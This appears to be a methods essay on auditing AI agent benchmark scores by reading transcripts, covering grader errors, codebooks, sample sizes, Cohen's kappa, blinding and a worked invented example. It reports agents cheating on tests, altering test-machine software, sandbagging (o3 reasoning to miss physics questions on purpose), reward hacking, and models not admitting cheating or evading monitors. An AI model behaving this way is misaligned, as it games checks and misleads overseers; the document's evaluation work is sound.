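| Total | 150 | 16 | 7 | 5 |

The grader was at fault in 16 cases, or 10.7%. Another seven tasks were broken, which brings the share of wrong verdicts to 15.3% (95% confidence interval 10.4% to 22.0%). On WebArena, an agent correctly listed five book recommendations and the grader rejected the answer. An AssistantBench agent ran into a search engine error and then a human-verification page. One OSWorld task required the battery percentage of a virtual machine that had no battery.

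Two language models from different companies, GPT-5.5 and Claude Sonnet, independently judged all 150 runs. Two groups of people then judged 104 of them without seeing each other's answers or the models': the 74 runs where the models had disagreed about the verdict or the cause of failure, and 30 where they had agreed. The final label for these 104 runs was the people's shared answer, or the majority vote where they differed. For the other 46, it was the models' shared answer.

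The two human groups gave the same verdict on 85.6% of their runs. Corrected for chance agreement, this is 0.59 on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect. Agreement between a human group and a model was only 0.19 to 0.32, though Dong and colleagues had deliberately loaded this sample with difficult cases. Within it, Claude judged 7.7% of the verdicts wrong, and one of the human groups judged 20.2% wrong. The choice of reader therefore affected the result about as much as the uncertainty from the small sample.

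The readers also found fewer cases of good work being rejected when Dong and colleagues removed the screenshots from the transcripts. GPT-5.5 found eight instead of 14, and Claude found six instead of ten. An evaluator who stores only the text of a run can't recover the screenshots later.

Because the audit covered no passes, it doesn't show whether these benchmarks are too harsh overall. *Agentic Reward Modeling* (2026) covered both passes and failures on OSWorld-Verified, a corrected version of one of the five. People read every run that the test scripts had passed and found no void passes. Two annotators found 37 and 35 wrong verdicts among the failures of an agent based on Claude Sonnet 4.5, with 34 in common. Some of the rejected agents had reached the right result by an unexpected route, such as typing a command instead of clicking through menus.

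People also make mistakes in the other direction. For *The Art of Building Verifiers for Computer Use Agents* (2026), an expert rechecked 30 runs that the human annotators of an earlier dataset had labelled as successes, and rejected eight. In one, the task was to find an item with a picture of a desktop screenshot, but the agent chose a phone screenshot, and the annotators apparently missed the difference.

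Recognizing good work that a benchmark has rejected can require expert knowledge. *FrontierPhysics* (2026), a benchmark of physics research tasks, asked the people who wrote the tasks to explain why GPT-6 Astra failed them. Reviewers then checked the explanations against the transcripts and output files. Of 168 runs, 9 had wrongly been marked as failures. Counting those nine as passes would raise the pass rate across all 168 by 5.4 percentage points.

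Errors of this size may barely change a ranking and still change whether an agent passes. Buchanan, Linderman and Re, in *Benchmarks as Software*, found defects in 28 of the 89 tasks in Terminal-Bench 2.0. Repairing them raised scores by up to 12 percentage points across 19 agents but barely changed their order. A buyer who only wanted the best agent would hardly have noticed the difference, but an agent that missed a fixed pass mark by ten points on the old version might have passed on the repaired one.

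Requiring an agent to pass every attempt at a task magnifies grading errors. If a grader wrongly rejects 10% of good attempts at random, an agent that never makes a mistake will pass all five attempts at a task only 59% of the time. Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues (2026), in *Log analysis is necessary for credible evaluation of AI agents*, used this five-out-of-five rule on τ-bench's airline tasks. They concluded from the transcripts that errors and ambiguities in the tasks had led the benchmark to underestimate frontier agents' performance by nearly 50%. A silent agent had passed 38% of the same tasks, so the benchmark also gave credit for doing nothing.

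### What leaves a trace, and what doesn't

Reading transcripts works best when the fault involves something the system did or wrote. A copied answer usually follows a search or a download. A broken task produces the same error message across systems. A refusal that the grader scored as a success is obvious from the reply. Templates are harder to notice in a single transcript, because "The chapter describes an important turning point" is a believable sentence about one chapter, but a reader who sees it in 40 transcripts will recognise it as a template.

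The reader needs the whole transcript, not just the finished work. Dan and colleagues describe agents that changed supporting software on the machine where the tests would run. The changes did not appear in the agents' submitted code, so the new version of the benchmark applies each submission to a clean copy of the machine before grading it.

A transcript may not show that a model memorised its answer. If a benchmark's solutions were in the model's training data, the model can write one down without searching for anything, and the transcript will look like that of a very capable programmer. CAISI's category of solution contamination excludes memorised answers because it covers only information that an agent obtains during the run.

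Evaluators can look for indirect signs of memorisation. *SWE Atlas* (2026), a coding benchmark, compares each passing solution with the reference solution, assuming that a memorised answer would resemble it closely. Its developers accept that low similarity doesn't rule out memorisation. A model could remember the idea of a fix and write it differently. High similarity isn't proof of memorisation either, since two programmers can independently write the same one-line fix.

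*Cross-Context Verification* (2026) proposes giving a model the same problem in several separate sessions, on the premise that it will repeat a memorised solution but vary one it works out afresh. That is plausible for a long program, but an easy problem with one natural answer would also produce identical solutions. The paper cites earlier research in which models could recall file locations up to 76% of the time for SWE-bench and up to 53% for outside material. This gap suggests that memory helps on the benchmark as a whole, but it doesn't identify which passes are invalid.

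A model's account of its own behaviour is also weak evidence. When UK AISI asked models whether they had done anything suspicious, the models did not consistently admit their attempts to cheat, and they described those attempts as wrong less than half the time. In some cases they may have misunderstood the rules. The reasoning that models wrote while they worked was not reliable evidence either. Models often took a forbidden action without writing any reasoning about it, and some considered whether an action would be cheating and then went ahead. Claude Opus 4.7, which decides how much to reason before each step, rarely wrote any reasoning for the forbidden action. UK AISI did not have full access to the reasoning of GPT-5.4 and GPT-5.5.

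In METR's tests, hiding the agent's reasoning from the monitor made it noticeably worse at detecting sandbagging, but made little difference for reward hacking because the shortcut was visible in the agent's code and commands. Kirgis and colleagues cite a case in which o3 reasoned that it should get physics questions wrong on purpose because a high score might be penalised. Without that passage, a reader would have seen only some wrong answers. METR suggests that detecting real sandbagging may require comparing a model's results across different tasks and evaluations, since each transcript could look like the work of a weaker model.

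## How should transcript reading decide whether a pass stands?

Reading transcripts can correct a false score, but it also gives the evaluator new choices, such as when to stop reading. Suppose a system scores 61% against a pass mark of 60%. An evaluator who distrusts the system can keep reading until they find enough void passes to fail it, while one who likes it can read ten sound transcripts and stop. Both can truthfully report that they read transcripts before announcing the verdict.

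Choosing when to stop reading transcripts can hide a serious problem. If a fifth of the passes are void, a random batch of ten has an 11% chance (0.8¹⁰) of containing no void passes. An evaluator who reads six batches has about an even chance of finding at least one such batch to report.

The reader's standard can shift too. The same vague reply may look like a failure from an unknown system but a concise answer from the system the reader hoped would win. A reader who knows the results and has no fixed criteria can therefore adjust the standard after the fact, even if each judgement is sincere. Dubois and colleagues advise researchers to begin by looking through transcripts by hand, but add that exploration alone doesn't provide rigorous evidence. *CAVEAT* (2026) is a study of agents that choose products online. One researcher coded 200 runs and another checked the codes, but *CAVEAT* describes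 this review as exploratory and bases its claims on separate controlled tests.

An evaluator who decides the verdict by reading transcripts has no separate test to rely on, so the rules for reading belong in the registration, along with the metric and the pass mark.

### A codebook with examples

In a hypothetical benchmark, a system answers 200 written complaints to a railway company. The system may consult the company's refund rules, and an LLM judge marks each reply as a success or a failure. Before the run, the evaluator writes a codebook that lists the reasons for voiding a pass, with examples of each.

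| Code | A pass is void if | Example that counts | Example that doesn't count |
|---|---|---|---|
| No reply | The output is empty or contains only an error message | "Request timed out" | One sentence that answers the complaint |
| Generic reply | The text would suit most other complaints equally well | "We are sorry about your journey and will look into it" | The same apology, followed by the correct refund |
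| Wrong subject | The reply ignores what the customer raised | Refund instructions for a customer who lost a bag | Advice about the bag that also mentions refunds |
| Copied answer | The system took the reply from the benchmark's own files | Opening the folder of model replies | Opening the refund rules |
| Other | The system did not do the task, for a reason not listed above | Any case for which both readers can state the reason | Clumsy wording, or a tone the reader dislikes |

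CAISI (2025) found that LLM reviewers did best with concrete examples of what to flag and what to leave alone. Its rubric also had an "other" category for cheating that fit none of the known types.

Readers can fairly enforce only the rules that the system received. In its old prompt for CVE-Bench, CAISI told agents to use only the information provided, although it considered downloading the target's source code reasonable. The new prompt allows this and forbids looking up details of the security hole. Improving prompts in this way also reduced false alarms from CAISI's reviewers.

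Excluding clumsy wording keeps readers from applying a higher standard than the benchmark's. For METR's *Many SWE-bench passing PRs would not be merged into main* (2026), four maintainers of open-source projects reviewed 296 AI-written patches, nearly all of which had passed SWE-bench Verified's tests. METR concluded that the maintainers would reject about half of the passing patches, even after allowing for inconsistency in their decisions. Some of the rejected patches did not fix the problem, but others were only verbose or ignored the project's style. A badly styled patch that fixes the problem still counts as a pass, although a company planning to use the agent would want to know about the style.

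The evaluator has to write the codebook from pilot transcripts and finish it before seeing the main run. *AgentRx* (2026), a study of why agents fail, shows how to do this. Three annotators read transcripts without fixed categories and wrote a note on each failure. They continued until they stopped finding new kinds of failure, then froze the definitions, applied them to the remaining transcripts and recoded the earlier ones.

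Pilot transcripts often expose gaps in a definition. While checking a program that detects refusals, Dubois and colleagues noticed that some models abandoned tasks and claimed the tasks were unsolvable, so they widened the definition of an indirect refusal to include this. The same change after the main run would be an amendment, because it could alter the verdict.

### How many transcripts to read

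Readers should pick passes to read at random. Dubois and colleagues recommend looking at successful runs with suspiciously few steps, runs that nearly hit a limit, and other unusual cases. This helps find faults, but the share of void passes among suspicious transcripts isn't a reliable estimate of the share among all passes. The evaluator can derive the random draw from the same public value as the task seed, so nobody can choose a convenient sample.

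Let *v* be the share of passes that are void. If *n* passes drawn at random include none, each draw has missed, which happens with probability (1 − *v*)ⁿ. The chance of finding at least one void pass is therefore

1 − (1 − *v*)ⁿ

With *v* at 5% and *n* at 59, this comes to about 95%.

| Share of passes that are void | Transcripts needed for a 95% chance of finding one |
|---|---|
| 1% | 299 |
| 2% | 149 |
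| 5% | 59 |
| 10% | 29 |
| 20% | 14 |

The same formula gives an upper limit on the share of void passes when readers find none. Setting (1 − *v*)ⁿ equal to 0.05 and solving for *v* gives approximately 3/*n*, because the natural logarithm of 0.05 is about −3. If readers find no void passes in 60 transcripts, the limit is therefore about 5%, with 95% confidence. This assumes that readers recognise every void pass they see. If they recognise only four in five, they need 74 transcripts instead of 59 to have the same chance of detecting a 5% rate.

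The sample has to be larger when the score is close to the bar. A system with score *s* and bar *b* can lose a share 1 − *b*/*s* of its passes before it falls below the bar. With a score of 66% and a bar of 60%, that share is 9.1%, and 32 clean transcripts are enough to rule out a higher rate with 95% confidence. With a score of 61%, the share is 1.6%, and the evaluator needs 182 clean transcripts. The evaluator can therefore register a rule for the sample size instead of a fixed number.

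Readers should sample passes individually instead of choosing 20 prompts and reading all three attempts at each, because attempts at the same prompt are not independent.

### Readers who don't know whose work they are judging

A reader needs the task, the rules the system received, the intended solution and the whole transcript. *How Do Agents Fail on AutoResearch* (2026), which examines agents on research tasks, warns that an agent may report a result its code never produced, and that the final report gives no sign of this. In *CodeTracer* (2026), a study of coding agents, annotators had the reference solution and could use the original environment to settle unclear cases.

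The reader should not know which system produced the transcript, what that system scored overall, how many void passes would change the verdict, or how the grader marked each output. A pile that contains only passes would reveal the grader's marks, so the evaluator can mix in some failures and transcripts from other systems, then shuffle the pile.

METR did not tell its maintainers whether a person or an AI had written a patch, but they did know that the patches had passed automated tests. Blinding can also fail if the text names the model or has a recognisable style. The evaluator can use a program to remove the names, and can check whether readers recognised the style by asking them at the end to guess which system they were judging.

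Readers should also work without seeing any automated verdict. *Failure as a Process* (2026), a study of 1,794 coding-agent runs with more than 63,000 steps, did the opposite to save labour. Claude Opus 4.6 drafted each set of labels with supporting evidence, and two people then independently reviewed the complete run and settled the labels. They agreed well, but both had started from the same draft, so their agreement would not have revealed a mistake in it that could have misled them both.

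Evaluators can use control transcripts to measure readers' errors. METR gave its maintainers 47 human-written patches that the projects had already accepted, and the maintainers accepted only about 68% of them. To reduce the effect of the maintainers' strictness on the models' scores, METR divided the acceptance rates for AI patches by 0.68. A model with a raw rate of 34% would get an adjusted score of 50%.

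For the railway benchmark, the evaluator already has controls for checking the readers. Outputs from trivial systems that the judge wrongly credited are passes known to be void, and reference replies are passes known to be sound. If readers void one reference reply in ten, they are probably also voiding some sound passes from the real system.

### Two readers and Cohen's kappa

Two people should read every sampled transcript independently, so that the evaluator can measure how far the verdicts depend on the reader. Suppose that they judge 60 passes on the railway benchmark as follows:

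| | Reader B: void | Reader B: sound | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reader A: void | 10 | 3 | 13 |
| Reader A: sound | 2 | 45 | 47 |
| Total | 12 | 48 | 60 |

They agree on 55 of the 60, or 91.7%. But two readers who each called most passes sound would agree often even if they never looked at the transcripts. Cohen's kappa, written κ, corrects for this. Let *p*ₒ be the observed agreement and *p*ₑ the agreement expected by chance from the readers' totals. Then

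κ = (*p*ₒ − *p*ₑ) / (1 − *p*ₑ)

Reader A voids 13/60 of the passes and reader B voids 12/60, so by chance both would void a share (13/60) × (12/60), or 0.043. Both would call a share (47/60) × (48/60), or 0.627, sound. Adding these gives *p*ₑ = 0.670, and

κ = (0.917 − 0.670) / (1 − 0.670) = 0.75

A kappa of 1 means perfect agreement, and 0 means no more agreement than chance. *CodeTracer* reports 0.73 for identifying the step where a run went wrong, and *How Do Agents Fail on AutoResearch* reports 0.85 for classifying failures. The 0.85 came from the last of five rounds in which three experts labelled a sample of 50 runs, so it reflects agreement among practised readers, and people new to a codebook may agree less.

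No single kappa value is adequate for every purpose, because kappa also depends on how common each verdict is. In *Latent Failure, Distant Repair* (2026), pairs of annotators judged whether agents had completed computer tasks. They agreed on 97.7% of the runs for one agent, with a kappa of 0.88, and on 98.6% for another, but with a lower kappa of 0.86. These figures imply chance agreement of about 81% for the first agent and 90% for the second.

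The effect is extreme when void passes are rare. If two readers each void one pass out of 60, but not the same one, they agree on 97% of the passes, yet kappa is slightly below zero. Publishing the four counts alongside kappa lets others see why it is low.

The plan also needs a rule for disagreements between readers. *Latent Failure, Distant Repair* used a third annotator, which works well if that person doesn't know how the others voted. Discussion doesn't require another annotator, but the more senior or persistent reader may prevail, so the evaluator should at least calculate kappa before the readers talk. If even the third reader can't classify a transcript, the plan can say that the pass stands.

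Disagreements that cluster on one prompt may come from the prompt rather than the readers. Anthropic defines a good task as one on which two experts would independently reach the same verdict. If readers keep disagreeing about a particular complaint, the complaint is probably ambiguous, and the evaluator should apply the registered rule for faulty tasks.

After the reading, the evaluator publishes each verdict with its code, the messages that support it, the two original judgements and any decision by the third reader. Outsiders can then challenge individual verdicts if they also have the transcripts. CAISI cites SWE-bench's public logs, which people used to work out how a loophole in the software's stored history had affected the leaderboard. When the prompts must stay secret, the evaluator can release transcripts for a representative subset and describe how the reading worked.

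### Veto or two-way audit

Under a veto, readers check only the passes, and they can withdraw a pass but never grant one. This makes it impossible to rescue a favoured system by reading its failures generously. Without the veto, a system that scores 58% on 600 outputs could reach 60% if readers reclassified 12 of its 252 failures.

Voiding wrong passes without restoring wrong rejections biases the score downward. Suppose a system does 380 of 600 tasks properly. The grader wrongly rejects 38 of these and wrongly credits 24 of the others, so the score is 366/600, or 61%. If readers find and void all 24 wrong passes, the score falls to 342/600, or 57%. The system then fails a 60% pass mark, even though its real success rate is 63%.

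A two-way audit avoids this by sampling failures as well. If *w* is the share of failures that were really good work, the corrected score is

*s* × (1 − *v*) + (1 − *s*) × *w*

where *s* is the original score. The two samples need the same codebook and the same blind readers, or the audit will look harder for one kind of error than for the other.

METR's main analysis of patches made the assumption behind a veto, treating every patch that failed the automated tests as unacceptable. To test this assumption, maintainers reviewed 31 such patches from 27 software problems and found that the tests had rejected good work on one problem, or 3.7%. Correcting for this changed the results little. But with only 27 problems, the true share could be as high as 18%. On benchmarks for agents that operate computers, Dong and colleagues found a higher rate than METR's.

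Reading failed transcripts also raises questions that a codebook may not have anticipated. Anthropic describes a τ²-bench flight-booking task in which Opus 4.5 found a loophole in the airline's policy. The grader failed the model, although Anthropic considered its solution better for the customer. Another reader might say the model violated the airline's intentions.

A two-way audit is better for estimating how often the system succeeds, because it corrects both false passes and false fails. A veto is better for a pass-or-fail verdict that may help to sell the system, because a false pass then does more harm than a false fail and the evaluator is strongly tempted to turn fails into passes. The evaluator can use the veto for the verdict, publish the two-way estimate beside it, and fix any grader faults found among the failures in the grader's next version. A two-way audit could also decide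 the verdict if the evaluator had registered it in advance and the blinding works.

### Language models as sorters

LLM reviewers can read every transcript and pick out the ones for people to read first. CAISI deliberately had its reviewers flag too much at first, including any internet search and any success that differed from the expected solution, because people could remove false alarms but might never learn about cases the reviewers missed. People then looked through the results and narrowed the rules.

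Using several models helped because their disagreements exposed unclear rules, and averaging their ratings reduced the effect of an occasional mistake by one model. CAISI also had to tell the models whether the agent had passed, because they struggled to work this out from the transcript. Giving them the intended solutions made them much more reliable on security puzzles, where the answer can be hidden in many ways. Human readers deciding the verdict should also have the intended solution, but it is better not to show them the grader's mark.

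Dubois and colleagues also warn that a reviewer model may start doing the task in the transcript instead of grading it, so the prompt has to mark where the transcript begins and ends. Reviewer models also report things that are not in the transcript, and asking them to cite the relevant passage makes this less common and easier to check. Anyone who changes the reviewer model has to validate the whole setup again. Searching for fixed words is a weak substitute, since their search for "dangerous", "not able" and "sorry" missed refusals that were phrased differently.

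An evaluator who reads only flagged transcripts will underestimate the void rate. Suppose a run has 600 passes and the models flag 60, of which people confirm 45 as void. People then read 60 of the 540 unflagged passes, drawn at random, and find two void. At that rate, about 18 of the unflagged passes would be void, for a total of 63, or 10.5%. Counting only the flagged transcripts would have given 45/600, or 7.5%.

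UK AISI tested its monitor against cases of cheating that people had identified by hand, to estimate how many it missed. This check is useful, but it can't reveal types of cheating that those people also missed.

*How Do Agents Fail on AutoResearch* uses a model to label all 800 of its runs after experts have settled the categories. That is reasonable for a survey of common failures, but people still have to confirm each decision to void a pass.

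### Subjective, slow and late?

Transcript reading is partly subjective, and the 68% acceptance rate for METR's human-written patches is good evidence of this. However, the maintainers rated the same patches as about 90% of the way to acceptance on average, so they mostly recognised good work and differed over whether it was quite finished. Under the codebook, readers judge whether the system did the task, which depends less on taste than whether a maintainer would accept the result. Kappa and the control transcripts measure the subjectivity that remains. An LLM judge's rubric contains similar judgements, but they stay hidden unless someone checks them.

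The objection about scale is correct if people have to read every transcript. Many of the 6,390 transcripts in AISI's *Assuring agent safety evaluations by analysing transcripts* run to dozens of pages. Reading them all at an hour each would take one person more than three years of full-time work. But the number of transcripts needed to estimate a void rate hardly depends on the size of the run. If two people each read 60 transcripts at an hour per transcript, they need 120 hours in total, whether the run contains 400 passes or 40,000.

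A small sample will miss rare cheating, as CAISI warns. If only 0.2% of passes are void, a reader needs about 1,500 transcripts to have a 95% chance of finding one. Removing 0.2% of the passes barely changes the score, so missing them hardly matters for a verdict unless the score is almost exactly at the bar. But someone who wants to know whether a model ever cheats needs the LLM reviewers.

Reading transcripts after the run does come too late to prevent effort being wasted on a bad benchmark. Attacking the benchmark before release, as BenchJack does, can remove many faults with less effort, and reading pilot transcripts can reveal others. Evaluators still have to read after the run because new models may find new shortcuts. When rule-breaking is common, CAISI suggests adding a check to the scoring that automatically fails offending runs. UK AISI says that cheating already slows its work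 to produce reliable results, and that faster model releases may leave evaluators too little time for the checks. An evaluator who runs out of time can still publish the score as a nominal pass.

### An invented evaluation from score to verdict

The railway benchmark has 200 prompts, and the evaluator runs the system with three sampling seeds, which gives 600 replies. All the figures below are invented. Before the run, the evaluator submitted several trivial systems. The best sent every customer the same apology, and the judge passed 41% of its replies, so the trivial floor is 41%. The evaluator registered a pass mark of 60%, the codebook and a veto, with void passes counting as failures.

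The plan also called for two people to read 60 passes drawn at random, and for the evaluator to calculate a 95% interval for the adjusted score. The overall pass would stand if the whole interval was at or above 60%, and the evaluator would refuse it if the whole interval was below 60%. Otherwise, the readers would read all the remaining passes.

The system scores 66%, with 396 successes. It needs 360, so it can lose 36, or 9.1% of its passes. For a sample of 60, using Wilson's formula for the interval, the plan has these consequences:

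| Void passes among the 60 | Consequence |
|---|---|
| 0 or 1 | The pass stands |
| 2 to 9 | People read the other 336 passes, and the pass stands if at least 360 of the 396 are sound |
| 10 or more | The evaluator refuses the pass |

The readers agree that ten passes are void and disagree about five, as shown in the table of their verdicts above. A third reader voids two of those five, bringing the total to 12 void passes. Of these, eight are generic replies, three deal with the wrong subject and one is a copied answer.

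The estimated void rate is 12/60, or 20%, and the adjusted score is

0.66 × (1 − 0.20) = 0.66 × 0.80 = 0.53

The 95% interval for the void rate runs from 12% to 32%, which gives an adjusted score between 45% and 58%. The whole interval is below 60%, so the evaluator refuses the pass. The evaluator would have refused it even if the third reader had upheld all five disputed transcripts, because the ten undisputed void passes were enough.

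The system could have passed if the evaluator had discarded void passes instead of counting them as failures. The estimate would then be about 317 sound passes out of 521 remaining replies, or 61%. CAISI suggests discarding cheating runs when they are rare, which does little harm. Here, discarding them would reward the system for sending generic replies that did not answer the complaints.

The veto does not account for good replies that the judge rejected. These replies would change the result only if they raised the corrected score from 53% to 60%, which would require about 21% of the 204 failures to be good work. The evaluator could estimate the actual share by reading a sample of failures and publish that estimate separately, but the registered verdict would remain.

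The system's adjusted score of 53% also can't be defended by comparing it with the trivial floor of 41%, because only the adjusted score excludes void passes. The floor is the judge's score for a generic apology, and readers would void nearly all of those passes.

The interval of 45% to 58% treats the system's 66% score on these 600 replies as exact and covers only the uncertainty from sampling 60 passes. This is enough to decide whether the run met its registered bar. For a claim about railway complaints in general, the interval widens to roughly 44% to 60% if prompts and attempts contribute equally to the variance of a single reply.
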